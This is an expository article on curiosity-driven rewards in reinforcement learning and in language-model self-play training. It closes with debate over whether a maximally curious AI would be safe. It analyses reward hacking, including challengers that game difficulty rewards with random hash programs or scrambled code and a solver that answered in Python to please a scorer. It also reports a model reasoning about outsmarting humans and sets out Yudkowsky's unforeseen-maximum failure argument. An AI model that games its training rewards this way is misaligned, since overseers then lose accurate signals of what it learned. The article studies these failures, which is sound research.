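In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues reduced the bonus steadily until it vanished halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. The researchers conclude that this method can either protect the task or make good use of curiosity, but that doing both is difficult. They attribute the good start to the bonus's standard weight being too high, because agents that began with half that weight in a separate test also learned faster.

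A fixed schedule can also fail to match when an agent needs to explore. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, phasing out the bonus generally worked better than keeping it constant. In the game *Carnival*, however, their own method gave curiosity more weight late in training, and the score rose sharply.

### Constraining the agent to do the task

Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the balance during training. It lets the agent be as curious as it likes provided that it loses no task reward. If J_E(π) is the task return of policy π and J_{E+I}(π) is the return from both rewards, the problem is to

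maximise J_{E+I}(π) subject to J_E(π) = max J_E.

In the gallery example, this rules out the gallery for any β. If several routes to the goal are equally good for the task after discounting, the agent may choose the most interesting one.

To solve the problem, Chen and colleagues replace the constraint with a price α ≥ 0 for falling short of it. The agent then maximises the sum of

(1 + α)·r_ext + r_int.

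The program trains two policies, one for this combined reward and one for the task alone. It raises α when the combined policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and lowers α when it earns more. With r_int at full weight, the gallery example needs an α above 44 before the combined reward favors the goal. The policies take turns collecting data, so the task-only policy can learn from places the combined policy discovered.

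EIPO had an estimated 0.65 probability of scoring higher than agents with only the task reward, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary bonus. Its probability of outscoring the phased-out bonus was 0.59. In games where exploration matters most, it did about as well as the best version of the ordinary bonus, so its gains elsewhere apparently didn't lead to worse results in those games.

The constraint refers to the highest possible task return, which nobody knows, so the program instead uses the return of the task policy it has trained so far. If neither policy has found the goal, both earn zero, and staying in the gallery satisfies the constraint. The method also assumes that the two policies behave similarly, because it uses data from one to estimate the returns of the other. The extra policy adds computation. In preliminary tests with the intrinsic curiosity module, the gains were less consistent.

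### Bonuses that cancel out

A different approach is to design the bonus so that it can't change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. They start with a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s, and add

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses when it moves back.

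Suppose the gallery has a potential of 10, the hall outside has 0, and γ is 0.99. Entering the gallery gives 9.9, each further step inside gives 9.9 − 10, or −0.1, and leaving gives −10. An agent that enters and stays forever gains 9.9 and then loses 0.1 per step, and those losses add up to 9.9 after discounting. If it leaves on the next step instead, it loses 10 × 0.99, or 9.9, so the total is zero in both cases, as it is for anything else the agent does.

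The same cancellation happens with any potential. Over N steps the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ·F = γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With the bonus it becomes

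Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of added reward (apart from rescaling) may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonus but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The bonus therefore acts only as a first guess about which states are good, and the agent corrects that guess as it learns.

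In tasks that end, the final term does not disappear. If an episode stops after 100 steps with the agent in the gallery, the agent keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 10, or about 3.7, which is more than the goal was worth. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode, so that the agent loses its 10 on the last step.

### Making curiosity cancel out

Curiosity rewards don't normally have this form. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that they may therefore change the best policy. They also depend on everything the agent has seen so far, while Φ(s) depends only on the current state.

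Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple way round both problems. The agent receives its curiosity reward F_n as usual until the last step of the episode, N − 1, when it has to pay everything back:

F′ = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting, so the episode's total discounted curiosity reward is zero. The agent's remaining curiosity reward, including the final deduction, depends only on what it has already collected, so its next action can't change it. In the gallery example, the goal is worth 1 and the gallery is worth 0 for any value of β.

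The proof assumes that the task has episodes and that later actions can't change a reward the agent has already received. Most curiosity rewards meet the second condition. The episode requirement excludes a setting that Burda and colleagues had found useful, in which curiosity returns continue across deaths. There also has to be a task, because with curiosity as the only reward, every policy would earn zero and be equally good.

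A bonus that totals zero can still help because the deduction that cancels it comes late. Forbes and colleagues explain that the agent takes a long time to connect this deduction with its earlier actions, and it explores in the meantime. The method therefore relies on the agent being slow to learn that the bonus totals zero. An agent that foresaw the deduction would have no reason to explore for the bonus, and the researchers acknowledge that in easy environments an agent may work this out before it has solved the task.

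They tested the method in a grid world where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was larger for places the agent had visited less often in the current episode. In one version, they also subtracted the average bonus at each step, so that the total bonus taken back at the end of the episode would be close to zero on average and the agent wouldn't learn to avoid places it usually reached late.

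| Method | Weak bonus: training steps | Steps to goal | Strong bonus: training steps | Steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never learned | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Bonus with repayment | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never learned | – |
| Repayment and average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The strong-bonus tests also used a higher γ, which is why the results without a bonus differ. The ordinary method learned fastest with the weak bonus, but with the strong bonus it produced agents that took detours, and the full method learned almost five times as fast. The version without the subtraction never learned the task with the strong bonus, despite the guarantee, because a guarantee about the best policy doesn't ensure that an agent will find it.

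### Longer games and a more selective correction

Subtracting the bonuses at the end becomes a serious problem in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, cancelling one unit of bonus received 100 steps before the end requires subtracting 2.7 units, and cancelling one received 1,000 steps before the end requires subtracting about 23,000. When Forbes and colleagues tried the method in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2025, neither version scored a point, though they ran each only once. They also tried a related method that subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. A delay of one step worked best, but the agents still scored less than with the ordinary bonus.

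Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) changes the curiosity bonus only when it would reverse a preference based on the task. The agent keeps separate estimates of expected task reward and expected curiosity reward. If an action is worse for the task than the agent's current policy but looks better once curiosity is counted, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good for the task but curiosity makes it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. Otherwise the agent keeps its full curiosity reward, and none of it is subtracted later.

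The method doesn't need episodes. Its proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. Both assumptions are doubtful before the agent has found any task reward. Until then, all actions look equally good for the task, so the formula raises the bonus for dull actions until they match the current policy, which weakens the preference for novelty when the agent most needs it.

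Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases in the correction during training, because value estimates improve with experience. It had the highest average score of all the methods in *Montezuma's Revenge* and was the one for which they report a statistically significant advantage over the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). The evidence for that advantage is modest because they tested three versions in a single game.

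## Language models rewarded for novelty or for setting themselves learnable tasks

Researchers now use similar rewards to train language models. After a model has learned to predict text, many developers train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct answer to problems in mathematics or programming. This requires many problems that suit the model's current ability. In one recent approach, a model writes the problems itself, and a reward for their difficulty replaces a curiosity reward.

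### Rewarding problems of the right difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in two roles. As the proposer, it writes short Python programs with inputs. As the solver, it has to work out a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct a program from examples. A computer checks the answers by running the programs, so nobody has to supply them. The solver tries each problem several times, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is

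r = 1 − s, or 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver. Nothing checks the answers. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the label, the challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|.

| Share of answers counted as correct | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
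|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (cannot occur) |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A share of zero can't occur in R-Zero because at least one answer always matches the most common one.

Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver ever gets right. The proposer can't control the exact number of successes, however. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

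1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when the solver has about a one in four chance (p ≈ 0.26) of getting the problem right on each attempt.

Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter programming model from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and mathematics tests. R-Zero raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics tests from 42.6 to between 49 and 50, depending on which table in the paper is used.

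The proposer's reward accounts for only part of these gains. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the average score was 45.4 instead of 46.8. In R-Zero, training on problems from an untrained challenger gave a score of 45.0 instead of 49.9.

### Difficulty as a substitute for learning progress

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as capturing how much the model should improve by training on a problem, but the formula uses only the success rate before that training. Suppose the solver gets each of two problems right half the time. After training, it gets the first right 90% of the time but still gets the second right half the time, because it can only guess. The proposer earns 0.5 for each problem, even though the learning progress is 0.4 on the first and zero on the second.

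There is a good reason to prefer problems with mixed results. In R-Zero, the solver learns by comparing its attempts at the same problem, and if they all succeed or all fail, the comparison gives it nothing to learn from. Absolute Zero compares each attempt with the average for the same type of task, so this reason applies to it less directly. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is p(1 − p), which is 0 at success rates of 0 and 1 and highest, at 0.25, when the rate is 0.5. Huang and colleagues cite a related result, that the divergence between the current solver and the best possible one is at least

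p(1 − p) / (2β²),

where β is a training setting. As a lower bound, this doesn't rule out a large divergence at p = 0, where the solver may have the most to learn. It also refers to the rate of correct answers, while p̂ measures only how far the solver agrees with itself.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that directly measuring how much progress a model makes from one task might take a full training phase. When a model learns from many examples at once, it is also hard to tell which of them helped, and the result goes out of date as the model improves.

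Some of R-Zero's figures allow a rough check of the substitute. Huang and colleagues drew 200 problems from each of the first three rounds of training and tested successive versions of the solver on them, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. Every problem had passed the filter for p̂ between 0.3 and 0.7. In the first round, the solver's accuracy on that round's problems rose from 48% to 59%. In the second it fell from 53% to 51.5%, and in the third it rose from 45% to 50.5%. With so few problems, changes of a few points could be chance, but similar levels of agreement evidently didn't guarantee similar progress.

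*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on R-Zero to train models that use tools to answer questions about images. It makes a related criticism, that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A confusing question may not need a tool, so working on it may not teach the model to use one.

The reward can also favour unanswerable questions. Suppose the challenger asks whether a coin landed heads or tails, and the solver picks one at random each time. Over ten answers, the challenger's average reward is about 0.75, and the question has an 89% chance of passing the filter. This example, which Huang and colleagues don't discuss, is a text version of the noisy TV. Training the solver on the majority answer would make it say "heads" more consistently, and the reward for that question would fade, but the challenger could ask about another coin.

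Checking answers with a computer doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a proposer in Absolute Zero writes a program that computes a cryptographic hash of its input and returns the last two bits. The program runs without errors and always gives the same output for the same input, so the answer is easy to verify. A solver that can't compute the hash and guesses afresh each time will pick the right one of the four possible outputs a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that earns the proposer the most reward. Nobody has reported a proposer that wrote such programs.

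### Repetitive, trivial and mislabelled problems

Researchers have observed simpler failures. The difficulty reward scores each problem separately, so a challenger that finds a high-scoring problem can earn more reward by writing similar ones. Huang and colleagues therefore group the problems in each batch by similar wording and subtract a penalty equal to the group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the problems are alike, each of them loses 0.25. Without the penalty, the solver's average score in mathematics was 45.8 instead of 49.1. Because the penalty depends only on wording within one batch, a challenger could still avoid it by rephrasing a problem or repeating it in the next batch.

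Absolute Zero shows the proposer some of its earlier problems and instructs it to write something different. When Zhao and colleagues left out the earlier problems, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8. They also tried showing mainly recent problems and reported "potential collapse" but gave no figures.

In another experiment, the researchers told the model to build new programs out of earlier ones so that the problems would get harder over time. The model often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's result, so the new problem was no harder than the old one.

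*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collapse in a more realistic setting. One model puts bugs into real software and then learns to repair them. When simply told to add bugs, it made superficial changes to single lines, and repairing these taught it little. The researchers got better results when they told the model to delete substantial pieces of code or undo changes from the software's history. They also set a minimum number of files that each bug had to affect. Trained this way, the model improved by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software.

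Zhao and colleagues use Python to automatically reject problems whose programs fail to run, use certain unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice. Two runs are a weak test of randomness, since a program that returns an unusual result one time in ten would pass 82% of the time. Their instructions also forbid random functions.

R-Zero has no such check on its answers, and its labels became less accurate. Judged against GPT-4o, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. As the problems get harder, the solver's majority vote is wrong more often, and the solver is rewarded for repeating the mistakes. The filter removes problems with p̂ below 0.3, partly because low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or its label is unreliable. Without the filter, the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. However, the filter also removes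 problems on which nearly all the answers agree, where the majority is usually most reliable.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds some human guidance to R-Zero by showing the challenger a few human-written problems and training the solver on medium-difficulty problems from both the challenger and the human collection. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the challenger when several solvers disagree. This should help when they disagree because they have learned different things. But two solvers that guess at random on the coin question also disagree half the time.

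Zhao and colleagues report that a version of Absolute Zero built on Llama 3.1 produced reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call for more work on safety but don't show that the proposer's reward contributed to this reasoning.

### Problems that are merely hard

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both a challenger that writes instructions and a solver that learns to follow them. A separate model rates each response, and the challenger's reward is the negative of the average rating for its instruction. Unlike the rewards in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, this one is highest when the solver fails completely, so the instruction that earns the most reward may be one that nobody could follow.

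Kuba and colleagues included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, partly to stop the challenger from producing meaningless text. In some experiments, the game still degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". They don't say how often this happened. The one pattern they describe came from the solver, which answered most instructions in Python code, even where code was clearly unhelpful, because one of the scoring models rated such answers highly.

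They then had a copy of the original model give each exchange up to seven points, for example for a clear instruction and a useful answer, and added this second score to the rewards of both the challenger and the solver. They tested this on a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing collection of instructions. Self-play without the extra score left its win rate against the original model roughly unchanged, at 40.0% compared with 40.9% before. With the extra score, the win rate rose to 43.1%. The researchers say that training with this score could continue effectively indefinitely, but the examples they print end after 1,500 rounds.

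Those examples suggest that the challenger was still drifting towards impossible requests. After 500 rounds, it asked how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it asked for instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver warned that this might be impossible, then supplied a design anyway. It said the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. One example doesn't show how common such mistakes were, but the request was clear and the answer looked helpful, which is what the extra score rewards.

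### What a perfect challenger would do

Wei and colleagues also ask what would happen if the challenger became very good at maximising its reward. In their system, a valid bug earns

r = 1 − 1.8·s, or −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1,

where s is the share of eight repair attempts that succeed. Success rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore earn −0.8, 0.1 and −0.8. This is the reward from Absolute Zero multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it favours the same success rate of about one in four.

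They argue that a capable enough challenger could hold the success rate at this value while the solver learned nothing. If the challenger could edit the tests, it could write one that passes at random with the right probability. Banning randomness wouldn't prevent this, since the test could compute a pseudorandom number from the text of the solver's code. If the challenger couldn't edit the tests, it could make the program itself fail at random and then scramble all the code so thoroughly that the solver couldn't find the fault. The scrambled code would be like encrypted text without a key, and the solver's best response would be to leave it unchanged.

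The challenger can also earn reward without trickery by setting only one kind of task. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, for example, the challenger can keep setting multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improves, which holds the success rate at the level the challenger is rewarded for. The solver learns for a while, but only how to multiply longer numbers. Wei and colleagues call this a tunnel-vision challenger and think it could also arise in systems like Absolute Zero.

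Neither strategy appeared in their experiments, and they say even a superintelligent challenger might not find the first if it were unaware of its training setup. They advise basing the problems on large and varied collections of real software and keeping the challenger close to its original instructions. They don't want self-play to explore all the consequences of its rules, as it does in chess, because the challenger's best strategy in this game is useless to the solver.

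### Novelty bonuses during reasoning training

A model can also get a bonus for novelty while it works on problems set by someone else. Without the bonus, training may settle too early on one way of answering, as it may in video games. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, bases such a bonus on the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The critic has several output heads that make separate estimates, and the bonus is the standard deviation of those estimates.

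Suppose four heads estimate the reward at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The standard deviation is about 0.22. If all four estimate 0.5, the standard deviation is zero, even though the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. The bonus therefore goes to text whose expected reward the critic hasn't yet learned to estimate, and it should fade with experience. This is the same idea as rewarding disagreement between predictors, which failed in video games with some kinds of noise.

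A bonus for improbable wording would be easier to exploit, because a string of random words is extremely improbable. Even a bonus based on the critic could encourage rambling if the model received it for every word. For example, if unfamiliar text earned 0.01 per word and a correct answer earned 1, 500 extra words of such text would earn as much as five correct answers. *CDE* limits the bonus with a weight, a clipping ratio and a scaling factor, so whether rambling increases the total reward depends on these settings.

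In Absolute Zero, the solver's answers grew longer during training even though it received no novelty bonus. They grew most on problems where the model had to find an input for a known output, which it did by trying one input after another. Longer answers alone therefore don't show that a model is rambling to earn a bonus. Testing that would require comparing models trained with and without the bonus and checking whether the extra text helps. Comparing the same models' confidence and accuracy would show whether the bonus makes them confidently wrong.

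Novelty bonuses don't always have a visible effect. Zhao and colleagues rewarded their proposer for programs that differed from earlier ones and, separately, for inputs and outputs that had rarely appeared before. Neither bonus significantly changed performance. The proposer already had instructions to write something different, so the bonuses may have added little.

### Rewarding a model's own certainty

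Other methods reward language models for being certain, so no one has to supply correct answers. Huang and colleagues list several that use a model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or the low entropy of its output as the reward. Intuitor, which appeared in 2025, is another such method. These rewards resemble rewarding an agent for accurate predictions, and a model that gives the same answer to every question is like the agent that stays in the dark room.

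Such a reward could help at first. Suppose a model answers a question with 7 in 60% of its attempts and 9 in the other 40%. The entropy of its answers is 0.97 bits, and would be zero if it always gave the same answer. If training strengthens the more common answer, the model ends up always answering 7. Accuracy then rises from 60% to 100% if 7 is correct, but falls from 40% to zero if 9 is correct. The reward is the same in both cases, so whether accuracy improves overall depends on how often the model's most common answer is right before training.

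The solver in R-Zero has a reward of this kind, because it earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority vote. If the solver adopted the simplest degenerate solution and answered 0 to everything, all ten answers would agree, none of the challenger's problems would pass the filter, and the solver would have nothing to train on. R-Zero is therefore a milder test of a certainty reward than training on a fixed set of questions.

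Even so, performance fell with longer training. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score and the accuracy of its labels as judged by Gemini. It also covers a version in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Two models: score | Labels correct | One model: score | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
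| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The version with two models lost 2.6 points in the fourth round, and the version with one model declined from the second round on. Both still scored above the untrained model's 42.6, so they lost only part of their gains. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored highest after the first round. Gemini also judged far fewer of the third-round labels correct than GPT-4o had, though on a different sample, so the exact share of correct labels is less certain than the decline.

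The cause of the fall in scores is uncertain. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main reason, because the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the model with 4 billion parameters was still improving at 48.8%. They suggest that training on self-made data may also reduce the variety of a model's output or amplify its biases. They suspect that using one model to both write and solve the problems leads to overconfidence.

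The argument about labels isn't conclusive, since a larger model may tolerate more errors. Repeating the later rounds with the same problems and correct labels would be a direct test. If the scores still fell, label errors couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Letting a language model decide what is interesting

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 framework, OMNI, uses a language model to choose tasks for another agent. They argue that agents exploit hand-made measures of interestingness, whereas a language model has learned from human writing what people find new and worthwhile. According to Schmidhuber and Herrmann, prompting a language model for tasks that humans would find interesting lets systems like OMNI search enormous ranges of tasks and avoid dull or repetitive ones.

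Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this has worked in practice but doubt how far it will generalise. They argue that OMNI in effect selects tasks that a human would want to learn next. People and machines have different knowledge and learn in different ways, so a task that teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing. They also argue that a language model has no special insight into what it could learn to compress, and that it may judge poorly in fields that humans haven't explored. They accept that humans and machines may eventually share a sense of what is interesting, but see no reason to assume that current models are close to this.

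The problems that interest people can differ from the ones a particular model can learn from. Most people would find a thousand long multiplications dull, but a model that still makes mistakes with carrying could learn from them. A weak model would get nothing from working on a famous unsolved problem that interests many mathematicians. Success rates are better than human taste for identifying what a particular model is ready to learn, but human taste is better for judging whether the learning is worthwhile. For example, a judge trained on human writing would probably reject the hash problem, even though the solver's success rate on it is ideal.

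A designer could therefore use success rates to find learnable problems and a language model to choose among them. This would reward the proposer for writing whatever the judge rates highly, and the experiments with self-play suggest that learned judges have weaknesses too, as with the scoring model that preferred Python. The extra quality score worked better, but the model trained with it did worse on Koala, a set of questions typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues think this was probably because their method favours orderly, structured instructions, while real users often write less tidily.

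## Does maximising curiosity serve human values? The argument and the replies

Curiosity rewards were supposed to remove the need to choose which problems are worth setting, but using a judge to decide this brings that need back. Some people have instead proposed making curiosity the whole purpose of a powerful AI. The main argument against this doesn't depend on a flaw in any particular formula.

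### Options that the designer never considered

Yudkowsky calls the problem an unforeseen maximum. In his example, a programmer tells an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy. The AI finds that it can produce far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces.

As before, U(π) is how well policy π does on the stated objective, and V(π) is how well it does on the intended one. The argument then has four premises:

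1. The designer considers a limited set of options. The one with the highest U, call it π₁, also has a high V.
2. The agent searches a larger set that includes π₁.
3. The larger set contains an option π₂ with a higher U than π₁ and a much lower V.
4. The agent is good enough at maximising U to find π₂ or something that scores even higher.

If all four hold, the agent doesn't do π₁. In Yudkowsky's account of the 2009 talk, π₁ is doing science and art, and π₂ is building the device that encrypts data and reveals the key.

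Few people would dispute the first premise. Yudkowsky suggests that people search for options that are attractive and normal, so a strange and useless option doesn't come to mind. The second premise depends on what the agent can do. An agent that controls only a joystick can't build a cipher machine, but one that can run code and watch the output can write one in a few lines of Python.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Yudkowsky defends it by saying that human values take a long description and that few possible outcomes are good, so the outcome that maximises a short formula will almost certainly be a bad one. He compares finding such a formula to finding a thousand-byte program that approximately reproduces the text of *Hamlet*. The comparison has a gap, because a very short program can print *Hamlet* if it can copy the text from a disk. Human values also exist in the world,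 in what people want and do, and a short instruction might point to them. But Yudkowsky's claim is about simple formulas that describe the outcome directly, and compression progress is one of these, since its definition doesn't refer to people.

For compression progress, the third premise doesn't need a general theory, because the encryption device is a specific example of π₂. A source of noise provides such an example for prediction error. An ideal agent that seeks information gain has no reason to pursue either, so the premise needs a different example for that agent.

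Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how capable the agent is. Suppose one in a million of the available plans involves an encryption device. An agent that tries 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries ten million is almost certain to. The weaker agent would look well behaved under the same objective. Yudkowsky calls it a "context disaster" when a system behaves well during development because its options are limited, then behaves badly once it becomes more capable.

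The argument therefore requires only an agent that can find the bad option, not an extremely capable one. Even weak agents can find some bad options, as the maze agents did when they fired a gadget at the walls. Skalse and colleagues mention another example, a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items. The boat harmed nobody, and extreme capability matters mainly because it affects how much damage an agent can do.

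### When a higher score can never do harm

A designer might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy unhackable. A proxy is trivially unhackable if it is equivalent to the true objective, meaning that both rank all policies in the same order, or if either is constant.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means some policy in the set stays in it when its action probabilities change slightly in any direction. On such a set, any unhackable pair of non-constant reward functions must be equivalent.

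The set of all policies that may act at random meets this condition. So does the set of all policies whose score is within a fixed distance of the maximum, however small that distance is, and the set of policies that take one particular action at least 99% of the time in each state. A designer therefore can't get the guarantee by considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic agents.

The proof is short if the agent may choose randomly between two policies at the start and follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose the proxy and the true objective are unhackable, and rescale both so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Some policy is then best on both, and another is worst on both. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ, and otherwise the worst, scores λ on both.

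Suppose a third policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.9 on the true objective. A mixture with λ = 0.75 scores 0.75 on both, so it scores higher than that policy on the proxy and lower on the true objective. This contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. Any difference between a policy's two scores leads to the same kind of contradiction, so every policy must score the same on both. Skalse and colleagues needed a longer proof for agents whose choices depend only on the current state, because those agents can't mix policies in this way.

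Unhackable pairs that are neither equivalent nor constant do always exist, however, for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. In the earlier example of a robot whose owner values three rooms equally, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never reverses one of the owner's preferences. The same reward becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on the proxy. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0, even though the owner prefers that result.

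The theorem doesn't directly apply to curiosity, because it covers finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A curiosity reward also depends on what the agent has already learned. Counting the predictor's settings and the stored history as part of the state can bring curiosity within the theorem, though Skalse and colleagues don't do this.

The comparison between the encryption device and a day of physics already shows, without the theorem, that compression progress is hackable. The theorem adds that, if the agent may act at random, no repaired version of the reward rules out hacking unless it ranks all policies as the designer would. A designer who could write that reward wouldn't need curiosity as a proxy.

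The theorem also doesn't show that a maximally curious agent would do harm. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the same policy is best on both the proxy and the true objective, so a perfect maximiser would do what the designer wants even though the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, because under it any behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true score is a problem, even one that the agent would never come across, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a faulty proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The case against maximising curiosity therefore depends on there being particular bad options with very high curiosity scores, and the theorem doesn't show that any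 exist.

### False learning and worthless learning

Critics of curiosity rewards make two complaints that are easy to confuse. One is that the agent earns reward without learning anything new, for example by walking from a noisy room to a quiet one or by forgetting something and relearning it. The other is that the agent does learn, but learns things nobody values.

Better measurement can in principle eliminate false learning. A perfect auditor would reward the agent only for knowledge that is true, new to the agent and permanent, and would give no extra reward for delay. The agent in the following thought experiment would pass every audit.

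The agent studies cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. If each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and that of one neighbour on each side, there are 256 possible rules. With two neighbours on each side there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and with three there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. For each rule, the agent works out which starting patterns die out, which repeat and which keep growing. It would need 136 years to study the rules with two neighbours on each side at one rule per second, and about 10²² years to study those with three, even at a billion rules per second.

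Schmidhuber's theory suggests that the agent would get bored once it had found what the rules have in common. But some cellular automata can carry out any computation, so no general method can predict what all of them will eventually do. The agent would always have more to learn about these rules, and it could also move on to larger ones.

The catalogue wouldn't be worthless, since mathematicians find some of these rules interesting and anyone who thinks knowledge is good in itself would give the whole catalogue some value. The objection only requires that hardly anyone would prefer it to medicine, physics and everything else people could do with the same resources. The objection also applies to the ideal information-seeking agent, because the catalogue could give that agent real information if it doesn't know in advance how the automata behave.

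*Maximal curiousity is not useful*, a forum post, distinguishes two reasons for wanting the truth. People usually want it because it helps them make predictions that serve their other goals, and those goals determine which truths are worth having. Someone can also want the truth for its own sake, like a child who loves dinosaurs. A maximally curious AI would want it only for its own sake, and would have no other goals that make a cure for malaria matter more than one more cellular automaton. Improving the auditor can't fix this, because its measurements are already correct.

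### The case for curious machines

Schmidhuber's case for compression progress, as Yudkowsky recalls it, was about how an AI would spend its time and did not cover how it would treat people. Schmidhuber's later forecast that survival among competing AI systems will settle which values count as good offers people no particular protection. His theory of interest suggests that a curious AI would pay attention to people while it was learning from them, and would pay them less attention once it stopped learning.

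Elon Musk has argued much more directly that curiosity would protect people. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also objected to programming morality into an AI, because someone has to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that an AI with a definition of good could easily flip to its opposite.

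Musk gave a fuller version of the argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that nobody can understand the universe without existing, so an AI with the goal of understanding it would want intelligence to survive and spread. The AI would also want humanity to continue, he argued, because it would be curious about where humanity is going. Musk doesn't expect people to control an AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are, so he puts his hopes in its values. He describes the outcome as probable but not certain, and thinks it is better to try than not. In a video reported in The News' *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, he calls his belief that a maximally curious AI would be safe an intuition.

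Musk repeated the idea in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and broadcast in October. He said that an AI curious about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity keep developing and reach other planets, according to HK01's Hong Kong news report *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*.

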